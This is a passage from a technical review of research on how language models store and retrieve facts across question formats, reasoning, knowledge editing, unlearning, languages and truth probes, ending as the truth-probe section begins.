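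The choice of facts also limits the conclusion. The masks cover only simple triplets that the model retrieves well in every format, such as 23 capitals in OLMo-2-7B. These facts probably appeared in many forms during training, giving models many opportunities to develop several ways to retrieve them. Results may differ for obscure facts or those that don't reduce to a triplet.

### Common machinery for reading facts

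Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, offer evidence for shared retrieval. They taught models new facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and found that the models could then say which language people in his city speak. The researchers distinguish components that store the new fact, earlier components that query it, and later components that turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Only the components that store the fact have to change when a model learns a new one.

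They used invented verbs to show that the mechanism for reading facts is separate from any particular fact. If John Doe "dax" Tokyo, then he "wug" the tiger, because Tokyo is paired with the tiger. They trained a model first on the "dax" facts and then on the "wug" implications, and recorded how the second step changed the weights. They then added that change to a copy of the model that had learned different "dax" facts. The average rank of the correct implication improved from 9.13 to 1.13, where 0 is the top rank. With a weight change from a model trained only on the implications, the rank was 8.38. So the first model had learned a procedure that also worked on facts it had not been trained on.

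The same paper contains evidence for separate storage. The researchers froze some of OLMo-7B's 32 layers while the model learned new facts, then tested two-step questions. The table shows average ranks, so lower is better.

| Layers frozen | The fact itself | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
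| All | 9.1–9.2 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model could learn the fact in either its early or its later layers, but each location supported only one kind of inference. A fact stored in the early layers can serve as the first step of an inference because later layers can still use it. A fact needed for the second step has to be available in the later layers, after the model has worked out the first step.

This could account for some of the separation found with masks. In the question about Bourg-la-Reine, France's capital is the second step, so answering may require a copy of that fact in the model's later layers, which a direct question wouldn't require. Two-step questions were the easiest to separate from other formats, with an average entanglement of 0.09. The explanation is less convincing for the open question and fill-in-the-blank formats, which ask for the fact directly.

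*Dynamic Weight Grafting* also found two pathways to facts learned in fine-tuning, one active while the model reads the entity's name and the other at the final token. Sometimes either pathway was enough on its own, and sometimes the model needed both, so separate pathways can be alternatives or parts of a single process.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give the clearest demonstration of an access failure in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small base model, on the capitals of invented countries. They presented each fact only as a statement to one copy, and in five forms, including a question and a command, to the other. They then trained both copies identically on a new set of capitals, all stated in the form "The capital of X is Y."

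Both copies completed the new statements correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Neither had seen the list entry form "- Capital of X:" in training. Given that prompt, the first copy never gave the right capital, while the second gave it 97.7 per cent of the time. Since both were trained on the new facts in the same way, the second copy's advantage must have come from its earlier training. Earlier training on currencies instead of capitals worked almost as well, and even earlier training on wrong capitals helped considerably.

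Jang and colleagues then used activation patching on the copy that had failed. They inserted the activation from just before the answer in a statement prompt into the list prompt, which raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 per cent. An activation from a prompt about a different country raised it to 95.1 per cent, and one from a prompt about a currency to 94.6 per cent. Those two activations cannot have supplied the answer, so the fact was already in the weights, but the list prompt had failed to produce the state needed to retrieve it.

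How the model stores a fact also matters. In a further experiment, the researchers shifted this activation towards the state of another form while the model learned new facts from unchanged statements. They then stopped intervening and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used for the shift. Accuracy was 94.3 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent after ordinary training. Learning seems to link the answer to the combination of the entity and the model's state at the time, so retrieval works if a later prompt produces a similar state. On this account, storage and access are hard to separate because the stored association includes the conditions for retrieving it.

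The experiments used invented facts and models of at most 1.5 billion weights, and they varied the wording rather than the operation the model had to perform. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which retrieved 60 per cent of the facts from list prompts without help. The results also don't explain the masks of Elhelo and colleagues, because the state that the small model lacked was the same for many facts, whereas each mask disabled one fact and spared others in the same format. The experiments do show that failure to retrieve a fact with one form of prompt is poor evidence that the fact isn't stored. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites similar evidence from other work, in which models ranked a correct answer first but failed to generate it even in many attempts.

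A model that learns facts first and is taught to answer questions later may still fail to answer questions about those facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies until they predicted the facts with more than 99 per cent accuracy, then taught them to answer questions about half of the people. On questions about the other half, accuracy was close to zero unless the original biographies had come in varied versions. According to the theory in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), later training of a very simple model need not revisit every fact to succeed, but it must cover enough of the relations and sentence patterns in which the model first learned the facts.

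The variety of the training data strongly affects how widely a model can use a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeating the same sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications. Repetition left a large gap between reciting a fact and using it, while varied examples reduced the gap to three or four percentage points. Facts also differ in how usable they are, even when a model can recall them all. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. A linear probe's success in reading a fact from the activations before fine-tuning was a better predictor than recall of how useful the fact would be for inference.

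## How reasoning, editing and unlearning carry across question formats

Elhelo and colleagues found small sets of components whose removal disables a single fact in one question format but largely spares it in others. Whether those components store the fact or only help to deliver it, a model that reasons before answering may retrieve the fact another way, and a developer who changes or deletes a fact in one format may leave it unchanged in others.

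### Reasoning after a format's components are gone

Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components for one fact in one format, then had the model either answer the question at once or first write a chain of thought (reasoning in ordinary text) of up to 200 tokens. The table shows how far Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell in naming the countries of 37 landmarks, with ranges across five formats.

| Components removed | Direct answers | Reasoned answers |
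|---|---|---|
| Those of the question's own format | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those of whichever other format did most harm | At most 8% | 11–31% |

The first row shows that reasoning makes up for much of the loss, but that alone could mean that a reasoning model gets more out of what remains of the usual route. The second row is the evidence that reasoning draws on several encodings of the fact. For example, the components for filling in a blank hardly matter when the model picks an option directly, but they may matter when it reasons first. One likely reason is that reasoning changes the format. A model asked to choose a number may first write "The Louvre is in France", which is closer to completing a sentence than to choosing, and then look for France among the options.

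The figures in the second row probably overstate the effect, because the researchers used the most damaging of four other formats for each fact. If each removal had a 5 per cent chance of disrupting the reasoning for some unrelated reason, the chance that at least one of the four would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Direct answers went through the same selection, but the search for components had penalised harm to direct answers in other formats and not harm to reasoning. The recovery in the first row doesn't have this problem, and the researchers also saw it in two OLMo-2 models and on four other relations.

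### Why reasoning recovers facts

Reasoning improves recall in intact models too. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compared reasoning models' normal answers to trivia questions with their answers after an empty reasoning section. GPT-OSS-20B answered 60.1 per cent correctly with reasoning and 45.2 per cent without. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 12.7 and 11.8 per cent. An empty section is an unusual input for a model trained to reason, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

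Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, avoided this by using three models with a built-in switch for reasoning. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and estimated how often at least one of *k* answers was correct. Reasoning raised this rate at every *k*, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions. Reasoning therefore brings out answers that the model would hardly ever give without it.

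The benefit of reasoning does not seem to come mainly from breaking questions into steps. In SimpleQA-Verified, 90 per cent of the questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that the more complex ones benefited more, though there were too few of those for a firm conclusion.

A second possibility is that reasoning helps by giving the model more computation, because each extra token means another pass through the layers. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the repeated sentence. On EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Repeating the sentence helped more than writing it once, so the gain did not come only from switching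 the model into its reasoning mode.

Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy with ordinary reasoning is 27.9 and 56.9 per cent on the two sets. If those figures are comparable, meaningless filler produces more than three quarters of the gain on a single attempt. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to what the model writes, but they base that claim on results over many attempts, where filler never matched real reasoning.

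However, the content of the reasoning does matter. The researchers extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that tied the answer to the question, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This helped considerably more than filler of similar length. Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly or after filler, but it could after a list that included the earlier kings. The answer could still appear elsewhere in the list, so for some questions the task may have become closer to choosing an answer than to producing one.

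Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. For these models, the researchers rejected the explanation that reasoning just makes answers more varied, so that one of them happens to be right, because the models became more consistently correct.

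For reverse questions, a model could produce the same pattern by listing candidate answers and checking each one, as it can with the options in multiple choice. This works only for facts the model has encoded. It would also explain why reasoning improved GPT-5's recall more on reverse questions (19 points) than on the others (12 points). The 12-point gain would need another explanation, such as extra computation or helpful related facts.

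Training can improve this kind of recall without visibly improving the reasoning. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct trivia answers, and its accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent on new trivia questions and from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent on a set of real search queries. The average length of the reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often named the right answer sooner. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) argues that this experiment doesn't separate better access from exposure to more data. In its own experiment, training on rare facts also led the model to produce common facts about other relations that it had previously failed to produce.

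All of these mechanisms could operate together, and several encodings could also contribute. Filler contains no facts, so its benefit can't come from restating the fact in another format. Related facts and candidate answers are statements, and writing them could engage components that a direct multiple-choice answer doesn't use. Repeating the removals of Elhelo and colleagues with filler in place of reasoning would help test this. If removing another format's components then did no harm, the harm in the original experiment would have to come from what the model writes.

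False facts in a model's reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that 41.4 per cent of reasoned answers on SimpleQA-Verified were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when they compared answers to the same question.

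### Changing a fact

Knowledge editing changes a model so that it gives a new answer to a question, ideally with no effect on unrelated knowledge. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) pointed out that one change implies others. If a model is edited to say that the Louvre is in Rome, it should also say that the Louvre is in Italy. They found that prominent editing methods often failed to make these related changes.

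Newer methods have the same problem. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve ways of updating five models with up to eight billion weights. It used 283 comparisons of cancer treatments published since the start of 2025, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. In each one, treatment A was better than treatment B, worse, or no different. Most methods taught the models to answer the original question and its paraphrases, but results were weaker when the question named B before A. No method meaningfully improved the models' open-ended comparisons or treatment recommendations.

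Some of the limited success on reversed questions may come from the model repeating the label it learned. "No difference" is the answer for 43 per cent of the full benchmark, and it remains correct when the treatments swap places. The recommendations, by contrast, could understate what the model learned. They depend on much more than one comparison, so they could stay the same even if the model had fully absorbed the new result.

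Storage in the weights can't be the only obstacle, because three of the twelve methods did not change the weights and instead looked up the evidence in a document collection. Either the search often missed the right document, or the models made little use of it.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using ten differently worded statements of each. They then rewrote the statements with new answers and continued training. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new one and almost never the old one, but they still said yes when asked whether the old cure was correct, and also said yes to the new one. The researchers had told the models to reason before answering, so reasoning did not remove the contradiction.

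A single store could produce this result. Suppose the disease has a strong association with the new cure and a weaker one with the old. An open question brings out the stronger association, while the model may answer yes to a yes-or-no question whenever the association is above some threshold. Nothing in the new training data stated that the old cure was wrong, so little in the training would have weakened that association. Real updates often have the same gap. For example, a report of a new champion seldom mentions that the previous one no longer holds the title.

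*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even when an edit made the correct next token likely, models that reason at length often returned to the outdated fact in their reasoning. This would happen if an edit changed only one of the several routes that help a damaged model recover a fact, because the model could still recall the old fact through the others. Repeated editing also damaged reasoning. After 100 edits, accuracy on reasoning tests fell almost to zero with most methods, although it fell less with AlphaEdit.

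Some failures occur because a model has stored a fact but cannot retrieve it. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examined edits that train a model on a whole passage. Models were worse at answering questions about facts from later in the passage, but placing the original preceding text before the question restored recall. The edit had tied each fact to the words before it. Similarly, the small models studied by Jang and colleagues could retrieve a capital only after certain forms of prompt.

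Edits seem to carry further when they act on the name of the fact's subject. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes entries in a memory that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens, including those at the end of the name. After 5,000 edits, 91 per cent of the facts used memory entries that no other edited fact used. For these facts, edits succeeded in 99.98 per cent of cases on the original prompts and 96.7 per cent on paraphrases. Paraphrasing is a weaker test than switching from producing an answer to judging one. But the name "France" appears in most questions about France, whatever their format, so an edit tied to the name can affect all of those questions. It would not affect a reverse question, which expects the name as its answer.

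### Deleting a fact

Developers use unlearning to remove private or dangerous information from a model. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested how well five unlearning methods work across formats, using facts about 200 famous people. Two of the methods train on questions and answers. Rejection tuning teaches the model to reply "I don't know", and direct preference optimisation also makes the original answer less likely. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation train on ordinary text about the person and make that text less likely. The researchers developed the fifth method, concept redirection, themselves.

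The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama3-8B-Instruct. In the last column, the model had to spell out the answer one character at a time.

| Method | Open question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 48.9 | 27.3 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
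| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| Concept redirection | 71.5 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 |

After rejection tuning, a model might no longer say when Stephen King was born but still pick 1947 from a list. The multiple-choice column slightly understates how much was removed, because a model that knew nothing would sometimes guess correctly. If there were four options, complete removal would reduce the probability of the correct answer from 71.5 to 25 per cent, a fall of 65 per cent. On that assumption, rejection tuning removed about 9 per cent of the advantage over guessing, and gradient ascent about 31 per cent.

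Rejection tuning made correct answers to open questions less likely for the people it targeted, but it also reduced their probability by 48.1 per cent for other people, so the model had largely learned to decline questions in that format. The two text-based methods suppress particular tokens, such as "1947", but a model can still answer correctly with "A" or by spelling out the digits. In Mistral-7B, gradient ascent reduced the probability of correct spelled-out answers by 54.8 per cent for the targeted people and by 41.5 per cent for others.

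These results don't show that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for multiple choice. Training the model to say "I don't know" or penalizing certain tokens can leave the stored fact unchanged, so the fact could still be available in other formats even if the model held only one copy.

Concept redirection changes one layer so that the name "Stephen King" produces a representation like that of someone else, such as Donald Trump. In Llama3, it removed more knowledge than the other methods in every question format, and reduced the probability of correct answers about other people by at most 7.8 per cent. This supports the idea that the formats share an early step in which the model recognises whom the question is about. In multiple choice, however, the correct option kept three quarters of its original probability.

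Elhelo and colleagues warn that reasoning may recover still more of the deleted knowledge, so an evaluation that forbids reasoning could make unlearning look more complete than it is. Recognition can also outlast recall without any attempt at unlearning. When Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre continued to train their models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to give the earlier answers collapsed, while their ability to verify those answers declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

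### What a test in one format measures

A test in one format measures whether a model can access a fact in that format, so the right tests depend on what the tester wants to establish. Success in one format shows that the model has the fact, if guessing or inference can't explain the answer. Failure in one format is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact. For example, reasoning helped the strongest models tested by Calderon and colleagues recall more facts, reducing the share they failed to recall from 26–34 per cent to 11–12 per cent.

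To show that a fact is gone from a model, a developer has to try many question formats and take the worst result, because an attacker needs only one format that works. The tests should include multiple choice, spelled-out answers and reasoning. After an edit, the developer has to ask the model for the new answer and also whether the old one is still true.

Whether a test detects side effects also depends on its question format. Ye and colleagues found that rejection tuning and direct preference optimisation had little effect on two general multiple-choice benchmarks, but significantly lowered scores on TriviaQA, which asks open questions.

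## Whether facts and skills are shared across languages

"The capital of France is Paris" and its Arabic translation state the same fact, and completing either sentence is the same task. Comparing languages is therefore a better test of whether knowledge is stored in a shared form than comparing question formats, because switching from an open question to multiple choice also changes the task. Large models represent common concepts in much the same way in several languages, but models trained from scratch in controlled experiments learned new facts almost separately in each language. Skills seem to carry over between languages more easily than facts, though not completely.

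### Invented facts in two languages

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained base models of 360 million and 7 billion weights on equal amounts of text in two languages. They added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, because counting how often ordinary training text states a fact in each language is impractical. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in documents with varied wording, with every combination of counts across the two languages. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages.

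To measure transfer into language A, the researchers fitted

accuracy in A = α + β(A) · *N*(A) + β(B) · *N*(B) + error,

where *N*(A) and *N*(B) are the numbers of times the model met the fact in each language. The transfer score compares the benefit of one exposure in B with the benefit of one exposure in A:

CL_eq(B→A) = 100 · β(B) / β(A).

The researchers then averaged the scores for the two directions. Suppose that 1,000 exposures in English raise accuracy on English questions by 40 points, and 1,000 exposures in Arabic raise it by 2. The score from Arabic into English is then 2/40, or 5 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the language of the question. Because the score is a ratio, a model doesn't get a higher score just for being better at learning facts.

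For English and Arabic, the score was 0.9 per cent in the smaller model and 5.9 per cent in the larger one. For English and Russian, it was 1.9 per cent in the smaller model. The bilingual models predicted English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, but the second language hardly helped with facts.

The score may be somewhat too low. Accuracy rises quickly over the first exposures and then more slowly, but the formula assumes a straight line. The slope of that line depends mostly on the facts shown 1,000 times. If transfer levels off sooner than learning within one language, the score understates transfer, though it is very unlikely to hide a large effect.

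### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, so these scores don't show which difference matters. Gaber and colleagues therefore trained models on two copies of English. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, token *t* in the first copy becomes token *t* + *V* in the second. The copies have the same grammar and the same word splits, but no tokens in common.

That was enough to prevent transfer. The score was −2.6 per cent in the smaller model and −1.5 per cent in the larger one. Values slightly below zero reflect noise and don't mean that learning a fact in one copy did harm in the other. Even when both copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1 per cent.

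The models had in effect learned English twice. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. A word's embedding in one copy of English did not resemble its embedding in the other, but the two sets of embeddings had a similar structure, and a linear transformation could largely convert one set into the other.

This test is in one respect harder than real bilingual training. Nothing in the text links a word to its counterpart in the other language, so the model would have to work out the correspondence from patterns of use alone. Real text contains links such as translations, borrowed words and numbers that look the same in both languages. These links evidently helped little with Arabic and Russian, but neither language uses the Latin script. They might help more with English and Spanish, which both use it.

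The table shows what happened in the smaller model when the researchers changed the training.

| Languages | Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English | No tokens in common | −2.6 |
| | 20% of each embedding tied to its twin | 8.6 |
| | 50% of each embedding tied to its twin | 82.7 |
| | Twins start with identical embeddings | 78.6 |
| English and Arabic | Ordinary | 0.9 |
| | Some words replaced by their translations | 2.2 |
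| | Extra objective to align activations | 2.5 |
| | Arabic in Latin letters | −0.3 |
| | Arabic in English tokens, word by word | 12.6 |
| | The same, with a shuffled dictionary | 3.0 |

Tied tokens share part of their embedding throughout training. When twin tokens started out identical but were not tied, training moved them apart and some of the transfer was lost.

For Arabic, the most effective change was to replace each word with the tokens of an English word of the same meaning, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar. Shuffling the dictionary removed most of the gain, so the shared tokens must also have the same meanings in both languages. The method raised the score for Russian to 23.3 per cent. Even then, reading a fact in the other language helped less than a quarter as much as reading it in the language of the question. Separate tokens are therefore enough to cause separate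 storage, but they can't be the only cause in real languages, unless the crudeness of word-by-word translation explains the remaining gap.

### What parallel copies cost

Howe and Wingate (2026) measured what a model loses by learning the same content several times in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They use "compartmentalization" to describe a model's failure to connect different presentations of one concept. The model treats them as partly or wholly separate, and in the worst case builds an internal copy of the concept for each. They also created copies of English that each had their own tokens, but divided the text evenly among up to eight copies. Their base models had between about one million and one billion weights.

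The models needed more data as the number of copies grew. With eight copies, a model of 42 million weights took five times as many training steps to reach a given prediction error as it did with one. Even with very long training, the error levelled off at a higher value when there were more copies, which suggests that the copies were competing for the model's limited capacity. Adding random tokens as a second "language" did not slow the learning of English, but adding Russian or a second English did, so the competition comes from text with structure to learn.

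When Howe and Wingate started all the copies with identical embeddings, a model of the same size learned as efficiently as with one copy. Gaber and colleagues used the same kind of start, but a gap in the transfer of facts remained. Average prediction error may be too coarse a measure to reveal such a gap.

The researchers then tried to make models unify the copies during training by presenting some texts twice in a row, each time in a different copy, as a translation exercise. A model with 14.7 million weights soon learned to translate almost perfectly, however many copies there were, but its prediction error on ordinary text did not improve until there were eight. With strong weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, six copies were enough if three quarters of the training text consisted of translation pairs. A model with one billion weights also improved with eight copies,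 but only when at least half of the text was in pairs, and it did not improve with two copies.

An added training objective that pulled together the activations for the same text in different copies showed a similar pattern. It removed about 84 per cent of the extra error with six or eight copies, 26 per cent with four, and none with two. One possible reason is that separate storage is more wasteful when there are more copies, so sharing has a larger benefit. Howe and Wingate don't claim to know the cause, and most of their results come from single training runs. Their experiments do show that a model can translate well and still learn the same content twice.

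They also trained models of up to 620 million weights on English and Chinese Wikipedia. Predictions were only slightly better with an ordinary shared vocabulary than with completely separate ones, which suggests that these models shared little between the two languages. The training was short, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger models. They cite Goldman and colleagues, who found that frontier models answering without reasoning often could not recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia stated it only in another. The failure could be in retrieving the fact or in storing it, as with question formats in English.

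### Concepts common to several languages

The best evidence for sharing comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger, post-trained model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and broke its activations down into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to one concept. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. Of 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential for all three.

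The researchers also tested whether Claude used these features. They suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This required about four times the features' normal strength, so other components probably also contribute in ordinary use.

Paragraphs and their translations activated many of the same features in the middle layers and fewer near the input and output. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. In preliminary work, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did. Unrelated paragraphs showed the reverse trend, so the model seems to build a shared representation as it processes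 the text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports circuits shared across languages, and describes changing the output language through a small set of features in the final layers.

A model could share concepts across languages and still store facts separately for each language. Words for "small" occur in many contexts in every major language, whereas Cultramive occurs in a limited number of documents. A model could therefore represent bicycles the same way in English and Arabic but connect Cultramive with bicycles only when it reads the name in English. Nobody has yet combined the two experiments by adding invented facts to the training of a model as large as Claude and then examining its features. The effect of model size is also unclear, because in the 7-billion-weight model of Gaber and colleagues, transfer improved between English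 and Arabic but not between the two copies of English.

### When a common representation forms

Whether facts learned in one language carry over to another may be settled early in training. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny base models of about two million weights on invented facts, such as where a person was born, in two artificial languages. The languages used different sentence templates, but names, cities and years had the same tokens in both. The models recalled over 99 per cent of facts in the language they had learned them in, and between 40 and 100 per cent in the other.

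To find out why the models differed so much, the researchers defined a language unification score:

Unification = average over facts of sim(*X*, *Y*) / sim(*X*, *X*).

Here *X* and *Y* are the representations of sentences that state the same fact in the two languages, and sim is their average cosine similarity. A score near 1 means that changing a sentence's language changes its representation little more than rewording it in the same language does. Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Models that transferred poorly went through an early phase in which their activations grouped sentences by language more than by fact.

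Blum and colleagues identified two causes. One is informativeness, or how much the language helps to predict the answer. If Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than German texts do, knowing the language helps the model predict answers before it has learned any individual fact. Transfer improved when the researchers balanced the answers across the two languages, even with no fact stated in both. The other cause is extractability, or how easily the model can identify the language. Transfer improved when the model read single characters that occurred in both languages instead of whole words that occurred in only one.

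Neither training for ten times as long nor using ten times as many facts helped. This fits Howe and Wingate's finding that models can remain compartmentalized long after they have learned to translate.

There is some evidence that the same factors matter in full-sized models. In four recent open models with three to seven billion weights, answers were more consistent with the English ones in languages that shared more vocabulary with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. However, languages close to English may also have more training text, which could explain part of the relationship.

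### The same game in eight languages

A model may have the same skills in every language even if it has learned different facts in each. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills depend on language in the instruction-tuned models Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, which have three to four billion weights each. Each model played against itself in six games, with the two players reading the rules and the state of the game in different languages. The rules and legal moves were identical, so if the skill did not depend on language, neither player should have won more often over many games.

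In more than half a million games, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral all played best in English on average, and Hebrew was among the weakest languages. Each score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of games, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The gap between a model's best and worst language averaged 0.28 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.56 for Ministral. The gap was largest in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing resources, and smallest in a simple form of poker. An invalid move that the model fails to correct counts as a loss, so some of the gap may come from trouble with instructions rather than poor play.

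Nim shows the skill itself more clearly because it has a known winning strategy. Players take objects from piles, and with two piles the strategy is to leave them equal. When Qwen and Ministral played in Arabic or Hebrew, the general strategy appeared less often in their output, and they made the best first move less often and won less. Most of the times the strategy did appear were in games where the model had switched to a Latin script while reasoning. The strategy was therefore in the weights, but the models often failed to retrieve it when reasoning in Arabic or Hebrew. Gemma's Nim results hardly depended on the language, so even a small model can avoid this problem.

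Changing only the language of the reasoning can restore much of the lost performance. Gemma's weakest language in noughts and crosses was German, with an average margin of −0.22. When it still read the game in German but reasoned in English, the margin rose to 0.20, close to the 0.25 it achieved entirely in English. Reasoning in Spanish raised the margin only to −0.14. In SimpleTak, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, reasoning in English closed about 60 per cent of the gap. These results suggest that much of the skill is common to both languages but the model uses it better when it reasons in English.

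The amount of text available in a language explains only part of the pattern. Malay had the least web text of the eight languages, but every model did better in Malay than in Hebrew. Malay uses the Latin script, which again suggests that tokens play a role. However, Qwen and Ministral did almost as well in Chinese as in English, even though the two languages use different scripts. The study did not test larger models, which may have smaller gaps between languages.

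### Instruction tuning in one language

Instruction tuning in English carries over to other languages, but it doesn't supply facts the model lacks in those languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned Llama 2 13B on 15,000 English examples and tested it in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Human judges scored its answers from 0 to 2. Outside English, the model scored 1.87 for using the right language but 1.46 for factual accuracy, compared with 1.80 for accuracy in English. For example, it explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often invented them in other languages. Neither translated training examples nor a more multilingual base model improved factual accuracy.

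This agrees with the evidence that models begin storing facts separately during pretraining. The ability to follow instructions also transferred across languages only under some conditions. After tuning on only 1,000 English examples, the model often replied in the wrong language, although its English answers remained good.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) cites two studies in which a little multilingual tuning had a large effect. In one, two or three languages in the tuning data were enough for models to answer in the language of the request. In the other, 40 non-English examples greatly improved how well models followed instructions.

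Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, tested whether two skills, solving maths problems and calling software tools, transfer across languages. They carried out 220 training runs on base models with up to eight billion weights. Training in almost any single language improved performance in all of them. Adding a second language to English raised accuracy in languages not used in training by a median of 3.4 points for tool calls and 1.6 points for maths. Some of this gain may come from extra practice, because the second language also doubled the number of training examples, although the added examples were translations of the same problems.

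The researchers also tested languages that they had left out of the training. Models trained on six or nine languages generally did as well in Spanish and Japanese, which have plenty of data, as models trained only on English and the tested language. Bengali and Swahili, which the study classes as low-resource because they have less data, more often needed to be included in the training. Good results in English therefore do not reliably predict results in an untested language, especially a distant one.

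Some tasks also depend on knowledge that exists only in the target language. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that tuning a model only in English to handle harmful content also helped in other languages, but that the model remained poor at recognising slurs in those languages.

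## Whether the signal for true and false is the same in every task

A model may represent whether a statement is true, as well as the facts behind it. If it did this the same way for geography, arithmetic and its own answers, one probe could detect falsehoods in all three. Researchers disagree about whether such a general signal exists, partly because they mean different things by "truth".

### Training a truth probe

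To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements they have labelled, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Australia" (false). For each statement they save the activation *h* at one layer, usually at the last token. The probe then estimates

*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*h*·*w* + *b*)).

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities, with a penalty on large weights. The resulting *w* is the truth direction. A simpler method finds the direction by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

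Two controls show that such probes can detect something the model has learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was 1.0 with the real weights of Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words of the statements instead of the model's activations. After training on number comparisons, it classified Spanish–English translations with 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 97 per cent for published probes on two Llama 2 models.

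The evidence is weaker for comparisons between numbers. When trained on statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" and tested on "*x* is smaller than *y*", the word-based control classifier was always wrong, presumably because a large first number makes one kind of statement true and the other false. On the same test, the published probe for the 13B model was right only 7 per cent of the time, so it may have learned much the same cue. The probe for the 70B model was right 55 per cent of the time.

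### True statements and correct answers

Other probes predict whether the model's own answer to a question is correct, as judged by a person or program that compares the answer with a reference. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, treat this as a separate line of research from work on whether statements in the input are true.

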